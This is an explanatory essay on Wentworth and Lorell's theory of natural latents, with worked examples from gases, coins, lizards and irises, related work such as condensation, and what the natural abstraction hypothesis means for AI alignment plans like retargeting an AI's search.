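| **20** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **21** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Either reading alone is enough to tell whether the gas is hot. Within each block of the table, all combinations are equally likely, so the readings share no other information. Whether the gas is hot is therefore a natural latent.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is. If Λ takes the value λ with probability P(λ), its entropy is

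H(Λ) = −Σ P(λ) log₂ P(λ),

where the sum runs over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, as does the question of whether this gas is hot. Each reading has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits. The *conditional entropy* H(A | B) is the average entropy that A still has once we know B. It is zero exactly when B determines A, so we can also write redundancy as H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

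Information theorists have studied both conditions since the 1970s. To find what two variables share, we can link each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it. The linked values form connected groups, and the shared information is which group we are in. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) calls this the *common part*. For the simplified gas, the groups are the cold readings and the hot ones. According to *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015), every pair of variables has a common part, and it is the largest variable they share, meaning that any other variable we can compute from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is a function of it.

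The entropy of the common part is the *Gács–Körner common information*. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) defines it alongside *Wyner's common information*, which is the least information that any mediator contains about the two parts. The *mutual information*, the average amount of information that each part gives about the other, lies between these two quantities. When the common part mediates between X₁ and X₂, all three quantities are equal and the common part is a natural latent. Otherwise, the two parts have no exact natural latent. For the simplified gas, all three quantities are 1 bit.

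### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if one latent variable, Λ, mediates between the parts and another, Λ′, is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. For example, anyone who knows the temperature and pressure of a gas can work out whether it is above 50°C.

In the exact case, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that some value λ of Λ leaves two values of Λ′ possible, a and b. Since Λ′ is equal to both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), each of these functions can take either value when Λ = λ. But X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know λ. The probability that f₁(X₁) = a while f₂(X₂) = b is therefore

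P(f₁(X₁) = a | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = b | λ),

which is greater than zero. This contradicts redundancy, because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must always agree. So every value of Λ leaves only one possible value of Λ′.

In the simplified gas, for example, if a mediator did not determine whether the gas was hot, the two chunks' readings would still have to be independent given that mediator, so sometimes one would be 10 and the other 20.

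A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. Because it is redundant, the theorem implies that any other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, since as a mediator it determines all the others. If two latents are both natural over the same parts, each determines the other, so they carry the same information and can differ only in their labels, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

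The axioms for clustering allowed many conflicting methods, but if two people each find an exact natural latent over the same parts, their latents can differ only in what the values are called.

### When can Alice translate her variable into Bob's?

The translation theorem answers the puzzle about Alice and Bob. It makes two assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
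- Each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂.

*Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.*

The "if" part follows directly from the previous theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and a natural latent is a function of every mediator.

The "only if" part follows because Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a valid mediator because once Bob knows it, X₂ adds no further information about it. If Alice's guarantee holds in this case too, her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition, and it mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

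A guarantee can fail if, for example, Alice uses the first chunk's reading (10, 11, 20 or 21) as her latent for the simplified gas, while Bob uses "hot" and "cold". Both latents mediate, and both models make the same predictions. But Bob's latent doesn't distinguish 10 from 11, so Alice's can't be determined from it. If they swap latents, the translation works, because Alice can tell from Bob's reading whether the gas is hot.

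The theorem guarantees that Alice can recover her latent from Bob's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may include a great deal that hers doesn't. In the die example, a researcher who finds activity in Bob's network that mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100 can conclude that it encodes the die's bias, possibly mixed up with other things. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding this activity or for separating out the bias.

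The theorem also depends on Alice and Bob agreeing about probabilities. People who expect emeralds to be grue make different predictions from the rest of us, so the theorem doesn't cover their model and ours together and can't show which is right. It applies to people who have learned to predict the same things, possibly with different concepts.

### Two thousand coin flips

A real gas meets the conditions only approximately, so the theorems would be of little use if they failed whenever a condition was slightly off. Wentworth and Lorell allow for an error in each condition, measured in bits:

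- The *mediation error*, ε_med, is the average amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still reveal about each other once we know Λ.
- The *redundancy error*, ε_red, is a limit on how uncertain Λ′ can still be, on average, when we know only X₁ or only X₂.

For two parts, the main theorem then becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

We can see why by supposing that we know Λ and then learn X₁. At most ε_red of our uncertainty about Λ′ will remain, so our uncertainty before learning X₁ is at most ε_red plus whatever X₁ reveals about Λ′. X₁ can't reveal more about Λ′ alone than about X₂ and Λ′ together. It reveals at most ε_med about X₂, and once we also know X₂, at most ε_red of uncertainty about Λ′ is left for X₁ to remove. Adding these up gives the bound, ε_med + 2ε_red.

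In their worked example, Carol has a biased coin. She thinks its probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and writes down the median result, which is the side that came up more often unless there is a tie. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias represents Λ. Flips are independent once Carol knows the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The median of the first batch represents Λ′. Carol can calculate it exactly from the first batch and can nearly always guess it correctly from the second. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

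Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches are practically certain to have more heads than tails. If it is within about 3 percentage points of fair, either side could easily come up more often, so the uncertainty is up to 1 bit. Such coins make up about 6% of the possibilities, so the average should be roughly 0.06 bits, which matches the actual value. The average error can therefore be small even when a few cases are completely uncertain.

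The bound can also be tightened. The first batch determines its own median, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. Counting the errors separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits, and calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

The median isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have close to 900 too, and knowing that both batches were mostly heads doesn't explain why the counts are so similar. The bias does explain it, and Carol can estimate the bias from either batch, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias as an approximate natural latent.

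But an estimate isn't an exact value, so they have used two versions of the definition. In the *deterministic* version, which this section has used so far, each part must almost determine the latent's value. The *stochastic* version only requires that, once you know either part, the other adds almost no information about the latent. The coin meets even this condition only loosely, because a second batch always halves the variance of Carol's estimate of the bias, which adds about half a bit of information however long the batches are.

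A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the difference with a room whose temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that once you know about the mirror, your skin reveals almost nothing more about the temperature, and vice versa. Neither shows the exact temperature, so it is only a stochastic natural latent. But there is a coarser variable that both reveal, namely whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs up. (This requires the mirror and the skin to change at about the same temperature.)

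Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one can be found in this way. They published a proof in August 2025, found an invalid step, and replaced it a year later with the proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result because it uses the deterministic version throughout.

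### Dogs in general and one dog in particular

The examples so far concern quantities like temperature, while the debate about natural kinds is mostly about categories like "dog". In an earlier essay, Wentworth and Lorell suggest two ways natural latents might be involved in such categories.

One concerns dogs in general. Any single dog may be unusual, for example by having three legs, so we can't learn from it what dogs are usually like. But if we pick 1,000 dogs at random and then another 1,000, we can learn nearly the same things about typical anatomy, behaviour and genes from either set. Once we know these general properties, we can learn little more about the dogs in one set by studying the other. The general properties of dogs would then be a natural latent over large sets of dogs, just as the coin's bias is over large batches of flips.

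Nobody knows most of this latent's value. The typical dog genome alone would take up about 1.2 gigabytes, and people had the concept of a dog long before they knew about genes. Wentworth and Lorell say they can't yet fully explain why it is useful to organise our thinking around a variable whose value we mostly don't know.

The other way concerns a single animal. We can tell that something is a dog from its face, its bark, its fur or its genome, so "this is a dog" is redundant over those features. It also explains much of the information they share. If we hear barking behind a fence, we expect fur and a wet nose, mostly because we have inferred that there is a dog. But a deep bark also suggests a large dog, so the category "dog" mediates between the features only roughly, and we would have to add size or breed to do better. The features must also be large enough to be informative, because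 we can't tell from a single atom what animal it belongs to.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* draws the same distinction for balls. "Balls in general" is plainly something we infer, but even "this ball" is a latent variable, because we observe a stream of sights and touches and explain them by supposing that one object causes them.

These two latents correspond to the two alternating steps of k-means. "This is a dog" is like the assignment of one point to a cluster, and the general properties of dogs are like the cluster's centre. So Wentworth and Lorell's proposal keeps Yudkowsky's picture of clusters in thingspace and adds a test for which clusters are natural. They expect a cluster like "dog" to appear whether we use genomes or visible features as the axes.

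We need to know which animals are dogs to find the general properties of dogs, and we need those properties to decide which animals are dogs. Wentworth argues that this need not be circular, because two equations can each define one unknown in terms of the other and still determine both, provided that the second equation isn't just the first one rearranged. In the six-lizard example, only three partitions into two groups have centres that lead back to the same groups, and two of these require a tied lizard to stay in its current group. The equations therefore leave a few possible answers once the features have been chosen.

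### What words could refer to

Wentworth and Lorell think natural latents may also explain how people learn words. A one-megabyte picture has 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures. If "dog" could refer to any set of these, a child would need an example for practically every picture to learn which set it was. Children need only about one to five examples, so they must have already narrowed the possible meanings to very few before hearing the word, by noticing patterns in the world.

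Other people must also notice the same patterns, even though they have seen different dogs. A word's meaning should therefore be learnable from any typical sample, which is roughly the redundancy condition. If words are also as informative as this condition allows, they refer to the largest redundant variables, which are natural latents whenever natural latents exist.

The child's problem resembles the ugly duckling theorem, since both start by allowing every set of things as a possible category. Unlike Lewis's natural properties, natural latents can be tested, because anyone with a model of some parts of the world can calculate the two errors. The argument about children shows only that people start with a short list of candidates, not that word meanings pass this test. The short list could also come from shared brains and needs, as Quine thought our sense of similarity did.

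In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell sketch how nouns and verbs might work. A teacup keeps its shape as it moves around, so we can tell the shape from the cup's state at any moment. After enough random movement, the cup's early and late states share no other information, so the shape is natural over moments in time. The cup's path through space is natural over its particles, because they all move together. "Teacup" might then refer to a cluster of similar shapes and "fall" to a cluster of similar paths. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge large gaps in the sketch, including which features of a shape to use when clustering.

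Categories that are "natural" in this sense can still depend on people. Laws are human inventions, but police officers and courts in the same country mostly apply the same ones, so an outsider could learn the laws from different samples of officers and courts but couldn't change them by adopting new concepts. Similarly, manufacturers could fill the gap between minivans and pickup trucks by building vehicles of intermediate shapes, but renaming the existing vehicles wouldn't change the clusters. A realist who wants natural kinds to be independent of human actions would therefore need a further condition.

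### Two clusterings of the irises

The same essay includes a small test on the iris data. Wentworth and Lorell ran a clustering program twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob. The program models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud in which the four measurements are independent, so the measurements share no further information once the cluster is known, and the mediation error is zero.

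The redundancy condition here is weaker than before. Alice and Bob must be able to identify a flower's cluster when any one measurement is left out, rather than from each measurement alone. This table shows how much information about the cluster they lose by leaving a measurement out.

| Measurement ignored | Bits lost, Alice | Bits lost, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
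| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

If we know Bob's cluster for a flower, our uncertainty about Alice's is at most the sum of Alice's column plus 0.198 bits, which we add because some flowers are hard to place even with all four measurements. This bound comes to 0.37 bits, and the bound in the other direction is 0.44. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits in both directions, compared with 1.57 bits when we know neither clustering. Knowing one run's clusters therefore removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the other's.

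Alice and Bob used the same program and the same four measurements, which makes their agreement less impressive. The mediation error is zero only because the program assumes independence, whereas real irises with long petals tend to have wide ones even within a species. The two runs also didn't make exactly the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to allow for this in the bound. The test does show that one can calculate the errors for real data, and that the guarantee can be tight enough to be meaningful.

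### Why no distances are needed

Every natural latent over X₁ and X₂ remains a natural latent if we rename the values of each variable separately, in any way that we can reverse. Redundancy still holds because f₁ and f₂ can undo the renaming first. The renamed values keep their probabilities, so the product rule for mediation holds too.

If we relabel the simplified gas's readings of 10, 11, 20 and 21 as 0, 50, 1 and 51, k-means with two groups no longer puts 10 with 11 and 20 with 21. It puts 10 with 20 and 11 with 21 instead. Whether the gas is hot is still a natural latent, because relabeling doesn't affect which readings occur together or how often. Natural latents also stay the same if the vet switches from kilograms to pounds, or if a teacher replaces log-odds with probabilities, a change that gave the students' density a second peak. But each part has to be relabeled separately, because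 mixing X₁ with X₂ creates new parts, which may have different natural latents.

Kleinberg's theorem doesn't apply to the search for a natural latent, where the input is the joint probabilities of several parts and the goal is to find a variable. The theorem's scale-invariance and consistency conditions both describe changes to distances, and the input contains no distances.

The exact case resembles one of the earlier ways around the theorem, which allowed distances of zero and used a function that grouped points linked by a chain of zeros. The common part similarly groups values linked by a chain of combinations that can occur together. Like a distance of zero, an impossible combination doesn't depend on any unit. In practice almost nothing is strictly impossible, so people have to work with small errors and decide how many bits they will tolerate.

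Researchers had already used information to avoid choosing a distance. The method in *Information based clustering* (2005) needs no predefined similarity measure and gives the same result however the data are represented. But a method with these advantages can still cluster badly. Several later methods choose the labels that have the highest mutual information with the data, and *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering* (2013) describes simple cases in which this fails dramatically. If each point gets a definite label, the mutual information equals the entropy of the labels, so every division into a given number of equal-sized groups scores equally well, however arbitrary it is.

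Redundancy excludes most of these arbitrary divisions. Somebody could split the irises into two random groups of 75, and the labels would have one bit of entropy. But no one could tell which group a flower belonged to from its petals alone or its sepals alone.

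## Which choices does the information-based definition still depend on?

To rule out the random split of the irises, somebody first had to decide to compare petals with sepals. Wentworth and Lorell assume that two people agree on a way to divide what they observe into parts, and that they assign the same probabilities to those parts. In practice, somebody also has to decide how much error to accept.

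### Dividing the world into parts

Suppose three lamps, A, B and C, are each on or off with equal probability, independently of one another. Two cameras film them, and we treat each camera's picture as one part.

| First camera shows | Second camera shows | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and C | whether A is on |
| A and B | B and C | whether B is on |
| A and B | C | only a constant, which carries no information |

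When both cameras show A, we can tell from either picture whether A is on, and once we know that, the rest of one picture doesn't help predict the other. Turning the second camera towards B and C changes the natural latent, although the lamps behave exactly as before.

If we can choose the parts freely, we can make any variable natural. Suppose the variable is whether an odd number of the three lamps are on. Let one part be this variable and the other be the full state of the lamps. We can work out the variable from either part, and once we know it, the first part adds no information about the second. The same construction works for whether an emerald is grue. This resembles the ugly duckling theorem, where allowing every property made all pairs equally similar.

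So the definition needs some limit on what counts as a part. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture the parts as separate in space or time, although their proofs don't require it. Separation blocks the trick, because the answer to a question isn't a region of space, unless somebody builds a device that displays it. Separation also helps explain why natural latents exist. In a gas, for example, chaotic motion destroys almost everything that distant chunks have in common except the temperature.

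There are still many ways to divide up space, but for some variables the choice hardly matters. Almost any two large, well-separated chunks of the gas can be used to identify temperature. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) suggests a general reason: large numbers of random interactions tend to preserve a few kinds of information and lose the rest. People can then use the same short summary of a system to answer many different questions about it. But Millidge also holds that a summary is good or bad only relative to the questions people ask.

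The size of the parts matters too. Carol can't learn much about her coin's bias from one flip, so the bias isn't a natural latent over single flips, but it comes much closer to being one over batches of 1,000. When the parts are moments in time, the gap between them also matters. A cup of coffee has nearly the same temperature now as in ten seconds, so the temperature is part of what those two moments share. By tomorrow the coffee will have cooled to room temperature however hot it is now, but it will still contain the same amount of sugar.

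### When no variable fits exactly

Even when the parts are fixed, an exact natural latent may not exist. Suppose two zoologists record the sex of each lizard they catch. Half the lizards are male, and the two records agree 90% of the time.

All four combinations of records can occur, so the common part is a constant and the Gács–Körner common information is zero. The dit software's documentation page *Gács-Körner Common Information* describes a game in which isolated players must all write down the same symbol. In this game, the zoologists could be sure of winning only by writing the same word for every lizard.

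Yet the records have something in common. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) reports that their mutual information is 0.53 bits and their Wyner common information, the minimum information an exact mediator must contain, is 0.87 bits. All three quantities would be equal if the records had an exact natural latent.

The simplest full explanation of the records is a hidden variable, which we can call the lizard's true sex. Each zoologist gets it wrong 5.3% of the time, independently of the other. They then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 = 10% of the time. The true sex and two simpler candidates have these errors, in bits:

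| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty given the first record | Uncertainty given the second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| The first zoologist's record | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The true sex | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Even much less noise than this rules out an exact natural latent. Suppose the second zoologist copies the first one's record for 99% of the lizards and tosses a coin for the other 1%. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner common information falls from 1 bit to zero.

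Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate. Their best reply to examples like this is to use larger parts. If five zoologists on each side record every lizard, and each independently makes a mistake 5.3% of the time, either side's records leave 0.008 bits of uncertainty about the true sex, down from 0.30.

Larger parts don't help as much with continuous quantities. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers pairs of measurements that follow a joint bell curve, as the readings of two thermometers in one room might. It uses the stochastic version of redundancy, where the error is the information that one reading adds about the latent once we know the other. For any latent and any two parts,

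total redundancy error = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + mediation error,

where I(Λ; X₁, X₂) is the information that the latent contains about both parts together, and I(X₁; X₂) is their mutual information. If the latent explains everything the readings share, the mediation error is zero. Any information it contains beyond what they share then adds to the redundancy error.

For two thermometers with correlation ρ, every exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for one of the readings. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the thermometers improve, and drops to zero only when their readings are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error, but the two can't both be very small. With a correlation of 0.8, the larger error is always at least 0.16 bits, and this lower limit approaches 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1.

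This is less serious than it sounds, because better thermometers also share more information. Two thermometers with a correlation of 0.999 share about 4.5 bits, so an error of 0.2 bits is a small fraction of that. But if the correlation is only 0.5, they share 0.21 bits, and explaining all of it requires a redundancy error of 0.29 bits for each reading.

Categories with a few distinct values fit the definition better than continuous quantities do. Enough independent evidence can make us practically certain that an atom has 17 protons, but another thermometer can always make our estimate of a temperature more precise.

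### How much error is acceptable?

In the zoologists' table, the tolerance determines which candidates qualify as approximate natural latents. If we allow errors of up to 0.3 bits, the true sex qualifies and the two simpler candidates don't. At 0.5 bits, either zoologist's record also qualifies, and at 0.55 bits a constant does too.

The translation theorem limits how much such rivals can differ, but the limit is useful only when the errors are small. With no mediation error and a redundancy error of 0.5 bits, the theorem guarantees that knowing one latent leaves at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 bit of uncertainty about another. This doesn't help with the lizard's sex, because we had only 1 bit of uncertainty about it to begin with.

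The required tolerance also depends on which version of the definition we use. Wentworth and Lorell switched to deterministic latents in their 2025 paper because the stochastic version had needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. They relied on their first proof that the switch lost no generality. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through that proof for about 20 hours before finding its fatal flaw.

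The replacement proof gives a much weaker guarantee. The flawed proof limited the deterministic latent's error to about 9 times the stochastic latent's. The new proof initially gave a factor of 1,771, which researchers then reduced to 96. The factor can't be lower than about 1.9. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees that a deterministic one exists with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly the full uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The true factor may be close to 2, which would make the guarantee far more useful.

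### Two people who almost agree

The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require two people to agree exactly on the probabilities of the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that this requirement is hard to relax.

Suppose a cable is meant to carry a million random bits. Alice believes it works, so the same bits appear at both ends. Bob believes it is broken and the two ends show unrelated random bits. Each gives the other a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, of being right.

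For Alice, the million-bit message is a natural latent between the two ends, with errors of only about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent, with errors about as small. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits. But the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the usual measure of how far apart their beliefs are, is only about 50 bits, so if Alice is right, looking at both ends will give on average about 50 bits of evidence for her view over Bob's. By making the message longer and the doubts smaller, we can make the difference between the latents as large as we like compared with the difference between the beliefs.

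Several readers replied that this may not be a fault in the theory. Alice and Bob disagree strongly, since fifty bits is the evidence you would get for a two-headed coin over a fair one from seeing fifty heads in a row. One reader compared their situation to a short scientific paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. The paper's result takes very few bits to state, but it can change how researchers describe the whole brain.

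In this example, a single variable also suits both people. Let its value be the message if the two ends match, and "mismatch" if they don't. After looking at one end, Alice is almost certain that the value is the message she sees there, and Bob is almost certain that it is "mismatch". Once Alice and Bob know the value, the ends share practically no further information. So both can use this variable as an approximate natural latent, and they disagree only about which value it will have.

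Wentworth and Lorell suggested a more general repair, constructing the latent by *resampling*. For each part, we draw a new random value from its probability distribution given the other parts, and these new values together form the latent. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain about the cable, but Alice and Bob would draw similar conclusions from any given value, differing by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a bound that holds for any two sets of beliefs, but called it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

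Their follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), concerns latents that remain natural when we change how much weight a mixture gives each possibility, such as a cable working or being broken. Such a latent is also natural for each possibility separately, but this helps only if people use such latents. In a discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell's side still acknowledged that their results can fail when people agree only approximately about probabilities.

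### Objections to the wider theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate two easily confused claims in Wentworth's broader research programme. The first is that many different minds learn to use similar concepts. The second is that the right mathematical description of those concepts is information that is repeated or conserved in the world. They wrote out formal proofs of several of the programme's results, but found that some of its key claims still lacked theoretical support.

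Wentworth mostly agreed. He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that the information shared by distant parts of the world can usually be summarised in a few numbers, and he accepted that this is arguably not true in general. For example, if Alice's cable works perfectly, the message is an exact natural latent between the two ends, but it is a million bits long and doesn't summarise anything.

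The theorems also don't show that minds will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should suit a mind that can store or transmit only a little information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit a mind that can't rely on any single observation. These are good reasons to look for natural latents in minds, but whether minds contain them is an empirical question.

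Another objection is that the definition is too broad. A population of obscure microbes could have as good a natural latent as dogs do, but hardly anyone needs a concept of those microbes. One reply is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, and different people are likely to encounter these latents. This plausibly explains which concepts people share, but it requires a further choice about how to measure the size of a part of the world.

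### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is also meant to show when different people will find the same latent variables, but it can use several latents at once. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of their questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

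Suppose guests ask what the cameras show, where the first camera films lamps A and B and the second films A and C. Each lamp takes one bit to record. The clerk then has to fetch this many bits:

| Notebooks | Question about camera 1 | Question about camera 2 | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all three lamps | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One for each camera | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One for each lamp | 2 | 2 | 3 |

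A notebook for each lamp is best, because the clerk never fetches an irrelevant lamp or the same lamp twice. No system can use fewer than 2, 2 and 3 bits, since these are the entropies of the answers. Eisenstat calls this *perfect condensation*. Lamp A's notebook has both tags and contains the natural latent between the two pictures. The other two notebooks have one tag each and contain what the pictures don't share.

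If we add a third camera that films B and C, there is no natural latent over all three pictures, because no lamp appears in all of them, yet the pictures aren't independent. The same three notebooks still work perfectly if we update the tags. Condensation therefore finds all three lamps and records which pictures each one appears in, whereas the natural latents gave us A or B depending on which two pictures we compared.

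Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must approximately correspond. The result is similar to Wentworth and Lorell's, and it also depends on the probabilities and on a choice made beforehand, here the list of questions. Eisenstat avoids calling the listed variables "observations", because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. According to Demski, Eisenstat is looking for concepts that people can share, and thinks Wentworth's approach relies too much on a single correct way of representing things. Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, because it also gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

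A perfect condensation doesn't always exist. Suppose one camera films only A, another films only B, and a sensor reports whether A and B match. Any two answers are independent, so they share no information that the clerk could put in a common notebook. Each answer therefore needs its own one-bit notebook, and a guest who asks all three questions gets 3 bits, although 2 would be enough because any two answers determine the third.

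Two good condensations can also fail to match one to one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. One way to describe a walk of 100 steps is to record the position at step 50, then at steps 25 and 75, and so on. Another description could start with step 40. Both work, because once we know the walker's position at a given step, earlier positions don't help us predict later ones. But their latents are positions at different times, so each latent in one description corresponds only roughly to a few in the other. This resembles the evenly spread lizards, which k-means divided where there was no boundary.

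Eisenstat acknowledges that his current definition of an "almost perfect" condensation includes many somewhat arbitrary choices, such as using a single number to limit several kinds of error. In one extension, the user must also say when one set of questions nearly contains another. He hopes that a better theory would show that the right choice is approximately unique.

### How these choices differ from choosing a metric

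Choosing probabilities is less arbitrary than choosing a metric, because probabilities can be wrong. The vet can't discover that kilograms are the wrong unit for weight. But if she believes that two tests agree 90% of the time and they agree only 70% of the time, she will make bad predictions, and further tests will reveal her error. People who start with different beliefs can also move closer together as they learn from the same evidence.

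The zoologists still have to choose a population. If they study only male lizards, sex never varies and can't be a latent that explains their records. The temperature of a gas similarly stops being informative if everyone already knows it. A realist who thinks sex and temperature are natural regardless of what anyone studies or knows would have to say which population and which state of ignorance have special status.

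Someone still has to choose how many bits of error to accept, which is much like choosing where to cut a hierarchy of clusters. Errors are easier to compare in bits than in centimetres, because a bit means the same thing for lizards, gases and dogs, but the unit doesn't determine how large an error is too large.

Choosing the parts can bring back the problem of choosing features. Suppose a botanist's table lists the length of each iris petal in both centimetres and inches. If we treat these two columns as the parts, the natural latent is the exact petal length rather than the species. The same would happen with any two columns that record the same fact. Listing mass, volume and density in Yudkowsky's thingspace made one difference count more than once, while here the repetition changes which variable counts as natural.

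Using regions of space as the parts avoids this problem, because both columns describe the same petal and so belong to the same part. That works well for a gas, where nearly any two large regions are suitable. But a biologist usually has a table of measurements, and has to decide which columns to include and which to group together before looking for what they share.

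## What do AI alignment plans need from natural categories?

A biologist who groups the wrong columns can look at the result and start again. Some plans for aligning AI would leave less room for correction, and they assume that a trained AI will divide up the world much as people do. Wentworth stated this assumption, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It has two parts:

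- For most parts of the world, a short summary captures the information that matters far away, and these summaries are the objects and concepts that people typically use.
- Minds of many different designs will learn approximately the same ones.

For example, an engineer can predict what a gearbox will do from the angle of each gear, without knowing where its atoms are. Natural latents later provided a mathematical account of such summaries, but the hypothesis still needs testing.

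An early test used a simulated network of randomly connected variables. Two distant regions had 110 variables each, but the information they shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports the claim that short summaries are enough to capture what distant parts of a system share. It gives little evidence about whether those summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of random networks.

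### Redirecting an AI's search

*Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* reviews "retargeting the search", a plan of Wentworth's that relies on the hypothesis. Suppose a trained AI contains a general search process, which takes a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. Researchers would find this process and the AI's internal representation of, say, "what the user intends", then make that representation the goal of the search. They wouldn't have to write a definition of "intends", or reward good behaviour and hope that the AI had learned the right goal.

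Critics doubt that an AI's search will be so easy to redirect. The chess engine Stockfish combines search with shortcuts for judging who is likely to win, and those shortcuts would be of little use if somebody changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that people redirect their own searches all the time. An office manager, for example, can find housing for thirteen visitors one day and deal with a neighbour's complaint the next.

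Even if the search can be redirected, the plan needs four things from the concept, and earlier results cast doubt on each of them.

| The concept must | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| be a discrete target, without nearly identical rivals | Two thermometers allow a continuous range of compromises between mediation error and redundancy error |
| exist in the AI | Two models can make the same predictions with different latent variables |
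| be possible to locate | The translation theorem provides no method for finding a latent in a network, and clusters in the network's activity depend on the metric |
| stay the same as the AI becomes more capable | Alice and Bob's different beliefs about a cable gave them natural latents that differed by a million bits |

Kleinberg's theorem is a smaller problem for the plan than these results are, because an AI can have a concept of trees without containing a clustering function that satisfies his axioms. The theorem matters mainly to researchers who use clustering to look for the concept.

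Stability may be the hardest requirement to meet. A more capable AI will make better predictions than we do, so its probabilities will differ from ours and the translation theorem won't apply. When people looked at wood under a microscope and learned that it was made of cells, they kept their concept of a tree and learned more about it. Wentworth sees this as a reason for optimism.

Other concepts are harder to apply in new circumstances. American law traditionally held that landowners owned the space above their land, up to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let them forbid flights, so the law changed. One reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* took this to show that people adjust their concepts to suit their purposes. Wentworth thinks instead that people had defined a natural concept badly and had to correct the definition. No fact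 about landowners before aeroplanes seems able to settle this disagreement. For the plan to work, an AI that had learned only the old concept would have to extend it to flights in the way people wanted.

### Is there a fixed menu of concepts?

Wentworth argues that researchers would not have to point at a concept very precisely, because natural abstractions are approximately discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but no other natural concept is almost the same as "tree". People on an island near the equator may have no concept of snow, and people who live with snow may distinguish many kinds, but two people who have the ordinary concept won't have slightly different versions of it.

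On this view, what a mind cares about affects which of the available concepts it adopts, but not which concepts are available. An alien indifferent to everything on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of trees, rather than a slightly distorted one.

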